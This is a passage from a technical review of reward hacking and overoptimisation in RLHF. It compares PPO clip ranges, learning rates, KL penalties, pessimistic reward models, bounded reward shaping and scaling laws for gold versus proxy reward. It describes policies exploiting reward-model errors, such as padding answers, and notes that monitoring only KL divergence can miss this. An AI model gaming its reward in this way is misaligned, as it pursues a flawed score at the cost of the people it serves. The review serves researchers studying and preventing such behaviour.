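In the dialogue runs, R2M's policies drifted further than the ordinary ones and still gave better answers, so the gain did not come from slower drift. The hidden states seem to matter, because replacing them with random noise lowered the length-controlled win rate to 25.4%, below that of ordinary RLOO.

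But the labels come from the reward model's own scores. If the model overrates padding, it will often label the padded answer as preferred, and training on that label could strengthen the error. The higher test accuracy suggests that this effect did not dominate in these runs, but the study does not track a gold reward during training. R2M's rising training reward is not a substitute, because the reward model is changing too.

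### A reward model that scores unfamiliar answers cautiously

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* tries to remove overestimates before PPO begins. Its method, pessimistic fine-tuning (PET), starts from an ordinary reward model and minimises

[ average score of the best-of-n responses − average score of a reference model's responses ] + β × prediction loss

The reference is the starting model, sampled with less randomness. The first part lowers the scores of the responses the reward model currently scores highest. The prediction loss, here weighted by β, keeps the model consistent with the recorded preferences. If padded answers win best-of-n selection, the fine-tuning can lower the high score for length with little increase in the prediction loss, unless the labellers' choices support that score.

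The team trained 1-billion-parameter Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts and had a larger language model compare their summaries with human-written ones. The starting model won 25.6% of these comparisons.

| Reward model used by PPO | Win rate with KL penalty | KL divergence | Win rate without KL penalty | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 9.2 | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 11.6 | 40.8% | 114.0 |

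The best evidence for this position comes from the two PPO runs without a penalty to keep the policy near its starting point. One won 7.2% of comparisons and the other 40.8%. The pessimistic run's quality did not collapse even though its KL divergence reached 114 nats, more than ten times that of the best ordinary run, so large drift is not harmful in itself.

The repaired reward barely beat the usual defence, though. It reached 40.8%, against 40.2% for an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty, a difference that sampling error or a different seed could produce. The method did better at continuing film reviews in a positive tone, scoring 98.3 against 91.8 for PPO with a penalty, but the judge that gave those scores had also produced the training labels.

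The proof behind PET assumes that the reward model can represent the true reward. Ackermann and colleagues reject this assumption. If they are right, a reward model can fit all the recorded preferences and still be wrong about responses far from that data, and PET's guarantee no longer applies.

### When a KL penalty cannot help

The ordinary reward model needed a KL penalty, but in theory that penalty can fail when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme overestimates are far more common than under a bell curve. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* cites Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) for this point.

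A short calculation shows why. Suppose a fraction p of the starting model's responses score above some high threshold t. A new policy gives such responses 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before. Its average score rises by at least about 0.01 × t, and its KL divergence from the starting model is about 0.01 × ln(0.01/p) − 0.01. The outcome depends on how fast t grows as the responses become rarer:

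| Distribution of scores | Rarity p | Threshold t | Gain in average score | KL divergence | Gain per nat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve, standard deviation 1 | one in a million | 4.8 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.6 |
| Bell curve, standard deviation 1 | one in a trillion | 7.0 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.3 |
| Heavy tail, p = 1/t² | one in a million | 1,000 | 10 | 0.08 | 120 |
| Heavy tail, p = 1/t² | one in a trillion | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.22 | 45,000 |

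With a bell curve, the gain in proxy reward per nat of KL divergence keeps falling as the responses get rarer, so any penalty weight eventually outweighs the gain from moving further. With the heavy tail, the gain per nat grows without limit, and no weight is large enough to stop the policy. The gold reward need not improve, since 99% of the answers are unchanged and the rest may be nonsense that the reward model scores highly. The KL divergence also stays tiny, so a developer who monitors only that would see nothing wrong.

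The calculation applies to the best possible policy under the objective, and a real run may never sample responses this rare. Bounding the reward removes the problem even in theory. If the reward lies between 0 and 1, a policy within 0.08 nats of the starting model can raise its average reward by at most √(0.08/2), or 0.2.

### Bounding the reward

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* builds such a bound into its method, Preference as Reward (PAR):

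reward = σ(score of the response − score of a reference response)

Under the Bradley–Terry rule, PAR's reward is the predicted chance that people would prefer the new response to a reference response from the starting model. By default, PAR averages this reward over ten references.

The S-shaped curve is steepest when the two scores are equal, so the policy learns quickly at first. Once a response is 5 points ahead, another point adds only 0.004 to the reward. With the paper's KL weight of 0.005, the policy benefits from that point only if gaining it adds less than about 0.84 nats of KL divergence. Without the curve, the limit would be 200 nats. PAR therefore makes a weak KL penalty effective at high scores.

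The team trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model, with PPO for one pass over about 33,000 prompts, using a clip range of 0.2 and a learning rate of 3×10⁻⁷. They then used DeepSeek-V3 to compare each policy with the starting model on AlpacaEval.

| Reward given to PPO | Length-controlled win rate | Answer length relative to the starting model | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.0% | 1.0 | 4.56 |
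| Unshaped score | 0.1% | 2.2 | 1.93 |
| Score clipped to one standard deviation around its running mean | 0.0% | 3.4 | 1.26 |
| ODIN's quality score | 0.0% | 4.1 | 1.36 |
| Five reward models with averaged weights | 60.7% | 1.2 | 4.73 |
| Score rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1.3 | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1.3 | 5.06 |

PPO with the unshaped score collapsed, even though its learning rate was below the usual range for RLHF. Training on ODIN's quality score, which was designed to ignore length, produced the longest answers, so a fix that works on one model and dataset may fail on another.

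The clipped score probably failed because its limits follow the running mean, so the allowed range rises with the policy's scores. PPO's clip similarly resets to the latest policy in every round. PAR instead measures each score against a fixed reference, the starting model's response.

Some of PAR's benefit may have little to do with reward hacking. Very large rewards make the critic's predictions unstable, which leads to erratic policy updates. In the unshaped run on Gemma2-9B, reward hacking came first, as the proxy reward rose while the win rate fell. Later the proxy reward collapsed too, which looks like a breakdown of training, since successful hacking would have kept it high. PAR also helped less with GRPO, which has no critic. The team expected this result if critic stability matters.

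The paper acknowledges that PAR does little for the best checkpoint of a run. PAR's main advantage is that it keeps the win rate high for longer, which gives the developer more time to stop the run. On Qwen3-4B, the run without reward shaping didn't collapse.

### Different outcomes from the same flawed reward

Defenders of update limits can reply that these repairs don't make a reward model accurate. After R2M's training, the reward model still disagreed with more than a fifth of held-out comparisons. PAR doesn't change which of two answers to a prompt gets the higher reward, because its curve always rises with the score. A padded answer that outscored a concise one before shaping still outscores it afterwards, by a smaller margin. As long as errors remain, the algorithm affects how far the policy exploits them.

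Several of these experiments support the reply. In the PET study, a KL penalty was enough to make PPO work with the ordinary reward model. In the PAR study, raising the penalty weight from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy reward and improved the win rate. Rafailov and colleagues found that IPO overoptimised less than DPO on the same preference data, and that the largest model showed little or no overoptimisation under IPO.

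However, most of the settings that made a difference don't control the size of each update. The KL penalty limits the total distance from the starting model, and IPO pulls each pair back towards a fixed margin, also measured from the starting model. SLiC stops pushing a pair once it passes the margin, as PPO does beyond the clip range, and it did no better than DPO. These comparisons show that the algorithm matters even when the reward is wrong, but they don't test whether lowering ε or the learning rate would have the same effect.

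## Whether the model still drifts when updates are very small

If small updates prevent reward hacking, a policy trained with a tight clip range and a low learning rate should stay close to its starting model. If they only delay it, the policy should keep moving away throughout training. Critics of the clip also expect drift, but they attribute it to tokens whose probability ratios escape the clip range, so it should come with a high clip fraction or at least a few extreme ratios. Those who blame the reward model can accept either answer, because they think drift does harm only where the reward is wrong.

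### How often the clip acts in RLHF

The clip can slow drift only if it acts, and in ordinary RLHF it seldom does. The best evidence comes from *Back to Basics*, a paper from Cohere. It found that less than 5% of the loss was clipped when PPO was used to train Pythia and Llama models of about 7 billion parameters on Reddit summaries and dialogue, at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. This held throughout training and for every pairing of model and dataset. The paper concludes that the policy changes slowly from one round to the next.

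They then switched off the clip on the ratio and a similar clip on the critic, which hardly changed the training reward. Next they removed the ratio itself and stopped discounting later terms when computing advantages. This left the plain policy gradient, in which only the learning rate limits each round. If anything, the reward rose slightly. GPT-4 also preferred the resulting answers. On summaries, the plain method won 70.4% of comparisons with reference answers and PPO won 67.6%. On dialogue with the Llama model, the figures were 52.3% and 32.0%. The gap can't be attributed to the clip alone, because the two methods also compute advantages differently.

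The clip fraction is low partly because the starting model is already fluent. After the first token of an answer, the Llama starting model gives about 60% of its probability to a single next token and more than 90% to the top 16. A probability can't exceed 1, so at ε = 0.2, a token that starts a round with a probability above about 0.83 can't cross the upper edge of the clip range, whatever the learning rate.

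Such tokens also dilute the clip fraction. Suppose a 200-token answer contains five points where the model chooses between stopping and adding more filler. Even if the ratios at all five are outside the clip range, the clip fraction is only 2.5%. The clip fraction can therefore be below 5% while the clip acts on most of the choices that matter for padding. The removal test is better evidence that the clip did little, because removing the clip would have changed the training curves if those few tokens had depended on it.

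A low clip fraction doesn't show that the policy stayed close to the starting model. The Cohere team plotted KL divergence from the starting model for two other methods but not for PPO, and they say they did not study overoptimisation. Their measurements of answer length suggest that some policies moved far from the starting model. All the Llama dialogue runs began from the same model, but PPO's final answers averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 39.1 for the plain policy gradient and about 60 for RLOO.

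### Steps per batch

The clip range ε can affect training only if the trainer takes more than one gradient step before generating new responses. With one step per fresh batch, only the learning rate limits how far the model moves in each round, and only the KL penalty limits how far it moves in total.

The Cohere runs took two gradient steps per batch. The clip could not act on the first, so if the 5% average covers both steps, up to about 10% of the loss may have been clipped in the second. PPO has more chances to clip in the other studies of drift, which take more steps:

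| Study | Learning rate | Responses per round | Gradient steps per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Back to Basics*, Pythia | 10⁻⁶ | 512 | 2 |
| *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* | 1.4×10⁻⁵ at the start | 192 | 4 |
| Zhu, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment*, 125 million parameters | 8×10⁻⁶ | 64 | 16 |
| The same study, 1 billion parameters | 10⁻⁶ | 64 | 64 |
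| The same study, 6 billion parameters | 10⁻⁶ | 64 | 128 |

The clip fraction logged during an update doesn't reflect the last step, because the trainer computes each ratio before the step that changes it. With one step per batch, the logged clip fraction is zero even if the learning rate is so high that the step ruins the model. To measure how far a round moved the policy, a developer has to recompute the probabilities of the same responses after the round ends.

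The clip has more effect when samples are reused, as the CFPO runs with sixteen passes over each batch showed. The sweeps of ε in mathematics training show that a tight clip can slow learning, but they do not show how far the policy ends up from its starting model.

### Long runs at low learning rates

Zhu and colleagues, at Berkeley and Microsoft, tracked that distance while testing a replacement for PPO. Their method, advantage-induced policy alignment (APA), gives each token a target probability and penalises the squared distance from it:

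loss = ( log p_current − log p_start − A / λ )²

A is the token's advantage, and λ sets how much a given advantage changes its target probability. With an advantage of 0.1 and λ = 0.1, the target is e (about 2.7) times the token's probability under the starting model. With λ = 1, it is about 1.1 times that probability.

APA ties its target to the starting model, which never changes. If the advantage stays at 0.1 for 20 rounds, the target is still 2.7 times the original probability. Under PPO, a token that reaches the upper edge of a 0.2 clip range in each of those rounds becomes about 38 times as likely. In practice the advantages change as the policy does, so APA's target can move, but its changes don't compound from round to round.

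The team compared APA with PPO on Anthropic's dialogue data, using Pythia models of 125 million, 1 billion and 6 billion parameters after supervised fine-tuning. A 6-billion-parameter reward model scored the responses. In each round, the policy wrote 64 responses of up to 128 tokens, and the trainer made two passes over them. The team trained only the last two layers of each policy and ran each experiment for 20,000 steps with three random seeds.

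The learning rates are ordinary for RLHF, but the runs are long. If each of the 20,000 steps was a gradient step at a constant learning rate, Adam could move a parameter by up to about 0.02 in the two larger models and 0.16 in the smallest, compared with 0.004 for InstructGPT. The limit was therefore five to forty times higher than InstructGPT's, though it applied to fewer parameters.

PPO's reward began falling partway through training on the two smaller models, while APA's remained stable. PPO performed worst when the policy had moved far from its starting model. On the 6-billion-parameter model, PPO was steadier, and its KL divergence from the starting model was slightly lower than APA's. The team suggests that the larger model may have needed less change to raise its score, or that its smaller minibatches helped. The smallest model also had a learning rate eight times higher than the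 others, so comparing model sizes doesn't isolate the cause.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the fall in proxy reward to the KL controller, which adjusts the penalty weight β during training. It raises β when the KL divergence is above a target and lowers it when the divergence is below. If the policy has drifted by 20 nats with β at 0.05, the penalty subtracts 1 point from its reward. If the controller then raises β to 0.2, the penalty for the same policy rises to 4 points. The policy can now gain more by moving back towards the starting model than by scoring well, so its proxy reward falls.

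To test this explanation, the team removed the controller from PPO on the 125-million-parameter model, using a single seed. With the controller, the reward fell midway through the run. Without it, PPO reached a higher reward than APA, but with much higher KL divergence. This fits the explanation, since with the controller, drift had triggered a penalty large enough to dominate the reward. But the team also reports instability without the controller, so it can't explain every failure.

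The score that fell in these experiments was the proxy reward, which rises during reward hacking. The fall means either that training became unstable and stopped achieving its own objective, or that the penalty was pulling the policy back. The run without a controller looks more like reward hacking because its proxy reward and KL divergence both rose, but without a gold reward it's impossible to say whether its answers got better or worse.

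Zhu and colleagues used GPT-4 as a judge in a separate experiment that trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to answer Stack Exchange questions. APA's answers beat PPO's at a similar KL divergence. The learning rate was 2×10⁻⁵, twenty times that of the larger Pythia runs, so the result provides little evidence about very small updates.

The Pythia experiments show that PPO can make a model drift far enough to cause trouble even when it trains only two layers at a low learning rate. We can't tell how much the clip contributed, because the team reported no clip fraction and didn't vary ε.

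### Collapse after tuning the learning rate

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) tuned PPO carefully but still ran into trouble at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. Their paper, *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, studies how RLHF makes models forget abilities they had before. They searched over PPO's learning rate, KL penalty weight, batch size and number of passes over each batch. For training all of a model's parameters, a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ gave the best balance between raising the reward and keeping training stable. Two passes worked best, and a batch size of 512 was more stable than 128 or 2,048.

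Even at those settings, runs could fail suddenly. The model would start refusing to answer or stop mid-sentence, and the average response length and proxy reward would drop together. Because the proxy reward fell, as it did in the Pythia experiments, the failure was a breakdown of training and not successful reward hacking.

Lowering the penalty weight β from 0.3 to 0.05 led to a higher final reward, as theory predicts. Below 0.05, models collapsed before reaching their best reward and ended up worse than those trained at 0.05. Lin and colleagues saw this pattern across more than 20 runs. They don't show KL curves for these runs, but the pattern is indirect evidence of drift. The penalty depends on the policy's distance from the starting model, so if a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ had kept that distance close to zero, changing β would have made little difference.

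The critic also seems to have been involved. Its prediction error rose sharply before or during each collapse. Lin and colleagues tried higher, lower and changing learning rates for the critic, without significant improvement. They had more success when they went back to the policy from three rounds before the collapse, gave it a new critic and trained only the critic for one round. The model then reached a much higher reward, but it usually collapsed again within 10 to 20 rounds.

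The repeated failures could mean that the policy had already drifted into a region where the critic predicts badly, or that a new critic needs more than one round to catch up. The restarts don't distinguish between these explanations, and neither requires steps that are too large for the clip.

Lin and colleagues also suggest that low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the model fixed, may reach a higher reward because a model with all its weights trained collapses first. If they are right, limiting the kinds of change that training can make, as LoRA does, helped where limiting the speed of change with a low learning rate had not been enough.

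### Learning-rate sweeps without a drift measurement

*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* found that PPO worked best at a learning rate of about 1.4×10⁻⁵, 14 times the rate Lin and colleagues chose. Each run in its sweep trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on 75,000 responses, or about 390 rounds of four gradient steps, with a KL penalty weight of 0.05 and a steadily declining learning rate. The evaluation scores were noisy, but some learning rates still did better than others after smoothing.

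With a fixed training budget, this kind of sweep favours higher learning rates, because a slower run makes less progress on reward before the budget runs out. The same paper plots reward against KL divergence from the starting model, but only for runs that vary the penalty weight, not the learning rate. So it measures how the learning rate affects reward, but not how it affects drift.

Haque, Islam and Karray (2026), in *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*, describe collapse at the usual clip range of 0.2. They trained five models of 70 to 410 million parameters on three text datasets, for 250 steps at a learning rate of 5×10⁻⁶. In one of the failures they identify, the policy starts producing incoherent output when the reward has extreme values and the KL penalty has no cap. They attribute this to advantages that "significantly exceed the clipping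 range".

That explanation compares two different quantities, since the clip range applies to probability ratios and has no fixed relation to the size of the advantage. A few extreme advantages can still dominate the direction of a batch's update, so there is reason to limit the reward or the advantage itself. Haque and colleagues rescale the rewards and clip them at three standard deviations. They also skip minibatches whose average probability ratio exceeds 5 and restore the previous weights when the new ones are no longer valid numbers.

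Their ablation, on the smallest model, doesn't test whether these measures prevent the collapse. One comparison run didn't train because a software problem had frozen its weights, and the other failed on its first minibatch because of numerical errors. Neither run got far enough for an extreme reward to damage the policy.

The full system completed all fifteen runs, and perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts reference text, stayed within 15% of its starting value. The proxy reward had a statistically significant rise in three runs and a significant fall, of about 1 point, in one. The runs were short and mostly ended close to where they began, so they can't show whether drift would have continued.

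Haque and colleagues also write the probability ratio with the starting model in the denominator, whereas PPO uses the previous policy. Taken literally, this would make the clip apply to the total change since the start of training, so tokens whose probability had already moved 20% in the favoured direction would get no further push in any later round. That would be a different algorithm from PPO. The notation may only be a mistake, since the team used a standard PPO library.

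They say that training was stable across the learning rates and clip ranges they tested, but give no values. *ODIN* does give its values and crosses three clip ranges with three learning rates, but it compares the runs by answer quality and length. None of these studies varies both settings and also reports how the KL divergence from the starting model changes with them:

| Study | Clip range | Learning rate | KL from the starting model | What the scores measure |
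|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Back to Basics* | On or off | Two values for PPO, then 10⁻⁶ | Not for PPO | Proxy reward and GPT-4's preference |
| Zhu and colleagues, Pythia runs | Not varied | Changes with model size | Yes | Proxy reward |
| Lin and colleagues, tuning PPO | Not varied | Grid search | No | Proxy reward |
| *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* | Not varied | Swept | Only when varying β | Training reward in the sweep |
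| Haque and colleagues | Varied, values not given | Varied, values not given | No | Proxy reward |
| *ODIN* | Three values | Three values | Not compared | GPT-4's preference and length |

Runs with even lower learning rates give less direct evidence, because they show changes in the answers rather than a drift curve for each setting. Answers still grew longer in the CFPO study's clipped run at 5×10⁻⁷ and in the PAR study's unshaped run at 3×10⁻⁷. One of Çağatan and Akgün's three models overoptimised at 5×10⁻⁸.

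Together, these runs make it hard to maintain that a low learning rate generally keeps a policy close to its starting model. They are consistent with the narrower claim that, for a given model and run length, some rate is low enough to keep drift small, but that is true almost by definition, since a learning rate of zero produces no drift. In practice, the necessary rate varies from model to model and can be so low that the model learns little.

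### Reading the clip fraction and the KL divergence together

A developer can learn more by looking at the clip fraction together with the KL divergence from the starting model. If the clip fraction stays low while the KL divergence keeps growing, the cause is probably a long series of small steps in a consistent direction rather than oversized steps. The clip measures each step against a reference that moves along with the policy, so these small steps can add up without being clipped.

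Each round needs to contribute only a little to the drift. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the size of the change. If each round changes a typical token's probability by about 0.14%, the KL divergence over a 200-token response is about 0.0002 nats per round. At ε = 0.2, the clip range allows a change more than a hundred times larger than that 0.14%, so the clip fraction is zero.

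After 500 rounds, the total depends on whether the changes agree:

| How the rounds combine | Distance moved, in rounds | KL from the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Each round moves in a random direction | √500, or about 22 | 0.1 nats |
| Every round moves in the same direction | 500 | 50 nats |

The clip fraction would be the same in both runs. The first policy has hardly changed, while the second has drifted further than the roughly 9 nats reached by the best PPO run with a KL penalty in the PET study. A real run should fall somewhere between the two, because batches push the policy in the same direction on some changes and in different directions on others.

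The rate at which KL divergence grows with the number of update rounds helps to distinguish noise from consistent drift. If doubling the number of rounds roughly doubles the divergence, most of the movement is noise, but if it roughly quadruples the divergence, the rounds are moving the policy in the same direction. The test works best early in training, before a KL penalty has begun to hold the policy back and while the changes are small enough that the divergence grows with the square of their size.

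In the same calculation, halving every step while keeping 500 rounds would reduce the consistent case from 50 nats to 12.5. Doubling the rounds to make up for the smaller steps would bring it back to 50, while the random case would end at 0.05 nats instead of 0.1. A lower learning rate with a proportionally longer run therefore reduces only the random drift.

Lowering ε is even less useful in the consistent case. It has no effect until ε is close to the size of the changes, around 0.001 in this example. Even below that, the first step of each round is unclipped and still moves the policy.

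Other combinations of the two measurements suggest different causes:

| Clip fraction, measured after the round | KL from the starting model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Flat | The penalty balances the reward, or the policy has stopped learning |
| Low | Growing | Many small steps in a consistent direction |
| High | Growing | Steps that are too large, or too many passes over each batch |
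| High | Flat | Large steps that mostly cancel out |

When the clip fraction is high, the size of the updates is the first thing to change. When the clip fraction is low but the KL divergence is still growing, a heavier KL penalty, an earlier stop or a better reward model is a more direct remedy. The first two limit how far the policy drifts in total, and the third improves the reward that drives the drift.

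Both measurements can miss a few tokens that change quickly while the rest stay the same. Recording the largest ratios in each round, as Engstrom and colleagues did for simulated robots, would reveal some of these cases.

Answers can also improve as the policy drifts, as they did in the R2M dialogue runs. A growing KL divergence is therefore a reason to check the gold reward, but it doesn't prove that the policy is exploiting the reward model.

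## Whether slow drift does less harm than fast drift

If a cautious run gives better answers than a fast run that ends equally far from the starting model, small updates have a benefit that stopping the fast run early cannot provide. If the answers are equally good, small updates only give the developer more time to stop training.

The useful comparison is therefore gold reward against KL divergence from the starting model, not against the number of steps.

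### The 2022 curves

The standard curves come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI. Their gold reward came from a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these comparisons and tested them on the rest.

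The team optimised against a proxy with a GPT-3 policy of 1.2 billion parameters, using either PPO or best-of-n sampling. They shifted the scores so that the starting model averaged 0, and rescaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1.

They plotted gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence, which behaves like an ordinary distance when changes are small. The two methods needed different formulas:

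best-of-n: R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

PPO: R(d) = d × (α − β × log d)

The constants α and β are fitted and differ between the two methods. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The PPO formula can't be right very close to the starting model, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives they tried fitted worse. Rafailov and colleagues later fitted the PPO formula to DPO and related methods.

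A larger proxy reward model gave a smaller β, so the gold reward peaked later and higher, while α for PPO stayed nearly constant. Gao and colleagues attribute β mostly to responses unlike the reward model's training data. If they are right, the damage depends on which responses the policy now produces, and how fast it got there has no obvious role.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" found that PPO used far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain, so it warns against using KL to compare different methods. The two methods looked much more alike when their results were plotted against proxy reward instead.

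### The peak at two speeds

With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold reward in the PPO formula peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) = e, or about 2.72, where it equals β × d, or about 1.36.

Without a KL penalty, Gao and colleagues found that KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew at a roughly steady pace. Suppose that d grows by 0.02 per round in a fast run and by 0.01 in a slow one:

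| d | KL (nats) | Gold reward | Fast run, round | Slow run, round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 | 50 | 100 |
| 2.00 | 4 | 1.31 | 100 | 200 |
| 2.72 | 7.4 | 1.36 | 136 | 272 |
| 4.00 | 16 | 1.23 | 200 | 400 |
| 5.00 | 25 | 0.98 | 250 | 500 |
| 7.39 | 55 | 0.00 | 369 | 739 |
| 10.00 | 100 | −1.51 | 500 | 1,000 |

Halving the pace of drift doubles the time to the peak but doesn't change the peak's height. The same is true if KL itself grows linearly with the number of rounds and the slow run adds half as much KL per round.

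After 500 rounds, the length of InstructGPT's run, the slow policy scores 0.98 and the fast one −1.51. The fast policy had also scored 0.98 at round 250, after half as many responses. A developer who looked only at the final models would miss this and conclude that the lower learning rate had prevented reward hacking.

### The KL penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues used no KL penalty in most of their PPO runs, but varied its weight in one set. In that set, the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved. A heavier penalty made the policy settle sooner, at a gold reward that the unpenalised run also reached before moving further. Gao and colleagues compare this effect to early stopping.

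The KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence, so the gap between proxy and gold reward grew. This result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. According to Lambert's textbook, however, a higher KL penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given KL divergence, though training may take more steps to reach that divergence.

The 2022 paper also contains a remark that favours slow drift. PPO's limit on how much the policy changes per round made KL from the starting model grow much more slowly, which appeared to lead to less overoptimisation than an explicit KL penalty did. The team did not know why.

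That is weak evidence for lowering ε or the learning rate. The team mostly used default PPO settings and kept them fixed throughout, so it never compared different clip ranges or learning rates.

The difference may come from the KL penalty rather than the speed of drift. Under the penalty, training favours whatever raises the proxy reward most per nat of KL, including any exploit that needs little KL, whereas the clip doesn't weigh reward against KL. This would explain the wider gap between proxy and gold reward under the penalty, but the experiments don't test it.

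### What would have to differ for the slow run to win

A slow run would give better answers than a fast run at the same distance only if its curve had a higher α or a lower β. If slower training reduced β from 0.5 to 0.4 in the example, the peak would move to d = 4.48 and rise from 1.36 to 1.79.

Less noise would not necessarily raise the peak gold reward. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can change in ways that add KL without affecting the proxy or the gold reward. Suppose that a fast run makes 2.72 units of useful movement and 1.5 units of random movement at right angles to it. Its total distance is √(2.72² + 1.5²), or 3.1, so its gold reward peaks at 9.6 nats instead of 7.4, but the peak is still 1.36. The slow run would look more efficient per nat, but its best checkpoint would be no better.

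The slow run's peak would be higher only if the random movement did harm, or if slow training favoured real improvements over exploits. Small steps might favour real improvements for a while, by reinforcing habits that are already common, but a fast run that stops early also favours those habits.

Collecting new labels during the run is a surer way to raise the peak. Gao and colleagues work out what happens if developers replace the reward model at regular intervals, so that k reward models each guide the policy over a distance of d/k:

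R(d) = d × (α − β × log d + β × log k)

With two reward models, the example's peak is twice as high and occurs at twice the distance, reaching 2.72 at d = 5.44. The formula assumes that α and β are the same for every reward model and that the distances add, and the team expects it to fail when k is large. Speed matters here only because labellers need time to produce the new comparisons.

### How the peak depends on the preference data

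In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (September 2026), Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias at MIT returned to these curves and asked how far a policy should move when its reward model has been trained on M comparisons. The 2022 team had varied the amount of data but found no simple rule for its effect.

Their answer is a ceiling on the gain in gold reward for any policy within K nats of the starting one:

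gain ≤ σ × √( 2 × min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

Here σ is the standard deviation of the gold reward across responses, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The ceiling has two parts because the policy's allowed movement and the amount of data each impose a limit. A policy that may move K nats can do about as well as picking the best of e^K draws, and the best of N draws from a normal distribution lies at most about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the average. Similarly, M comparisons can cover at most 2M responses and provide no information about the rest.

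To test the claim about data, the team used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached, with n up to 8,192.

For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. When the labels were noisy, log M fitted slightly better than √(log M). The peak therefore grows very slowly with data, but the results for the smallest proxy give little basis for choosing between √(log M) and log M.

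The paper mostly extends the 2022 curves. It derives the same early rise in proportion to √K from a simple model and adds a dependence on the amount of data, which the earlier curves lacked. The useful KL budget grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons raise it by about 2.3 nats. The ceiling flattens once the data run out, whereas the 2022 formula for PPO turns downwards.

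The study doesn't show whether slow drift does less harm than fast drift, because the team trained no policy. They used best-of-n and a method that reweights stored responses, neither of which has a learning rate. The upper limit contains no term for speed, but two policies at the same distance can fall short of it by different amounts. PPO also uses much more KL than best-of-n, so developers can't use the 2.3 nats as a stopping rule for PPO.

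### Equal distance, unequal answers

More recent experiments contradict the simplest reading of the 2022 result, that distance alone determines quality. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) models which responses the reward model can score reliably and keeps the policy within that region. Its policies avoided overoptimisation at KL divergences larger than those at which policies with an ordinary KL penalty failed. In a more extreme case, the pessimistic reward model kept PPO's answers good at 114 nats.

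Those methods change which responses the policy favours. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing the route the policy takes in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They kept the reward model fixed and periodically reset the KL penalty's reference to the current policy, which had also helped in Ackermann's earlier work with Ishida and Sugiyama.

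In theory, the resets should be equivalent to a weaker penalty. The best policy under a penalty of weight β multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales. Doing this i times, each time starting from the previous result, multiplies the original probability by e^(i × reward/β) and rescales, as a single penalty of weight β/i would.

The experiment did not support this. Pythia models with 1 billion parameters summarised Reddit posts, and a separate reward model supplied the gold scores. No fixed penalty weight matched the resets on a plot of gold score against KL divergence. Models trained with resets also won 78.1% of comparisons with reference summaries, against 62.2% for models trained with a fixed penalty. Resets helped in two of the other three models, but made little difference on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters (82.0% against 82.5%).

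Ackermann and colleagues attribute this to how sharply the reward changes with small changes to the policy's parameters. The reward climbs quickly after each reset, and the gradient is large. If training continues after the reward levels off, the gradient shrinks and the policy settles in a flatter region, where such changes barely affect the reward. The reward model was also more accurate on the policy's own answers in these regions. The team argues that exploits tend to be sharp peaks, where an odd piece of formatting scores highly but a nearly identical answer doesn't.

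Their proof covers continuous actions, not text, and they acknowledge that a reward model could be wrong in a region where its scores are flat. Padding may be an example, since a reward model that overrates length could give similar scores to many long answers.

The resets take many more gradient steps, so in that sense the better run was slower. But the benefit came from continuing to train after the reward had stalled, not from smaller steps. The team also tested a direct version, which penalises large gradients and drops the KL penalty. They tried learning rates of 10⁻⁶, 3×10⁻⁶ and 5×10⁻⁶ for each method. The direct version worked best at 5×10⁻⁶ and the others at 3×10⁻⁶.

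The direct version also gave the best answers in a test on general instructions. A training program stopped every run early according to its win rate, and GPT-4.1 Nano judged the answers:

| Size of Qwen2.5 model | Starting model | No penalty | KL penalty | Resets | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 17.4% | 18.5% |
| 1.5 billion | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 27.1% | 29.2% |
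| 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 49.2% | 59.2% |

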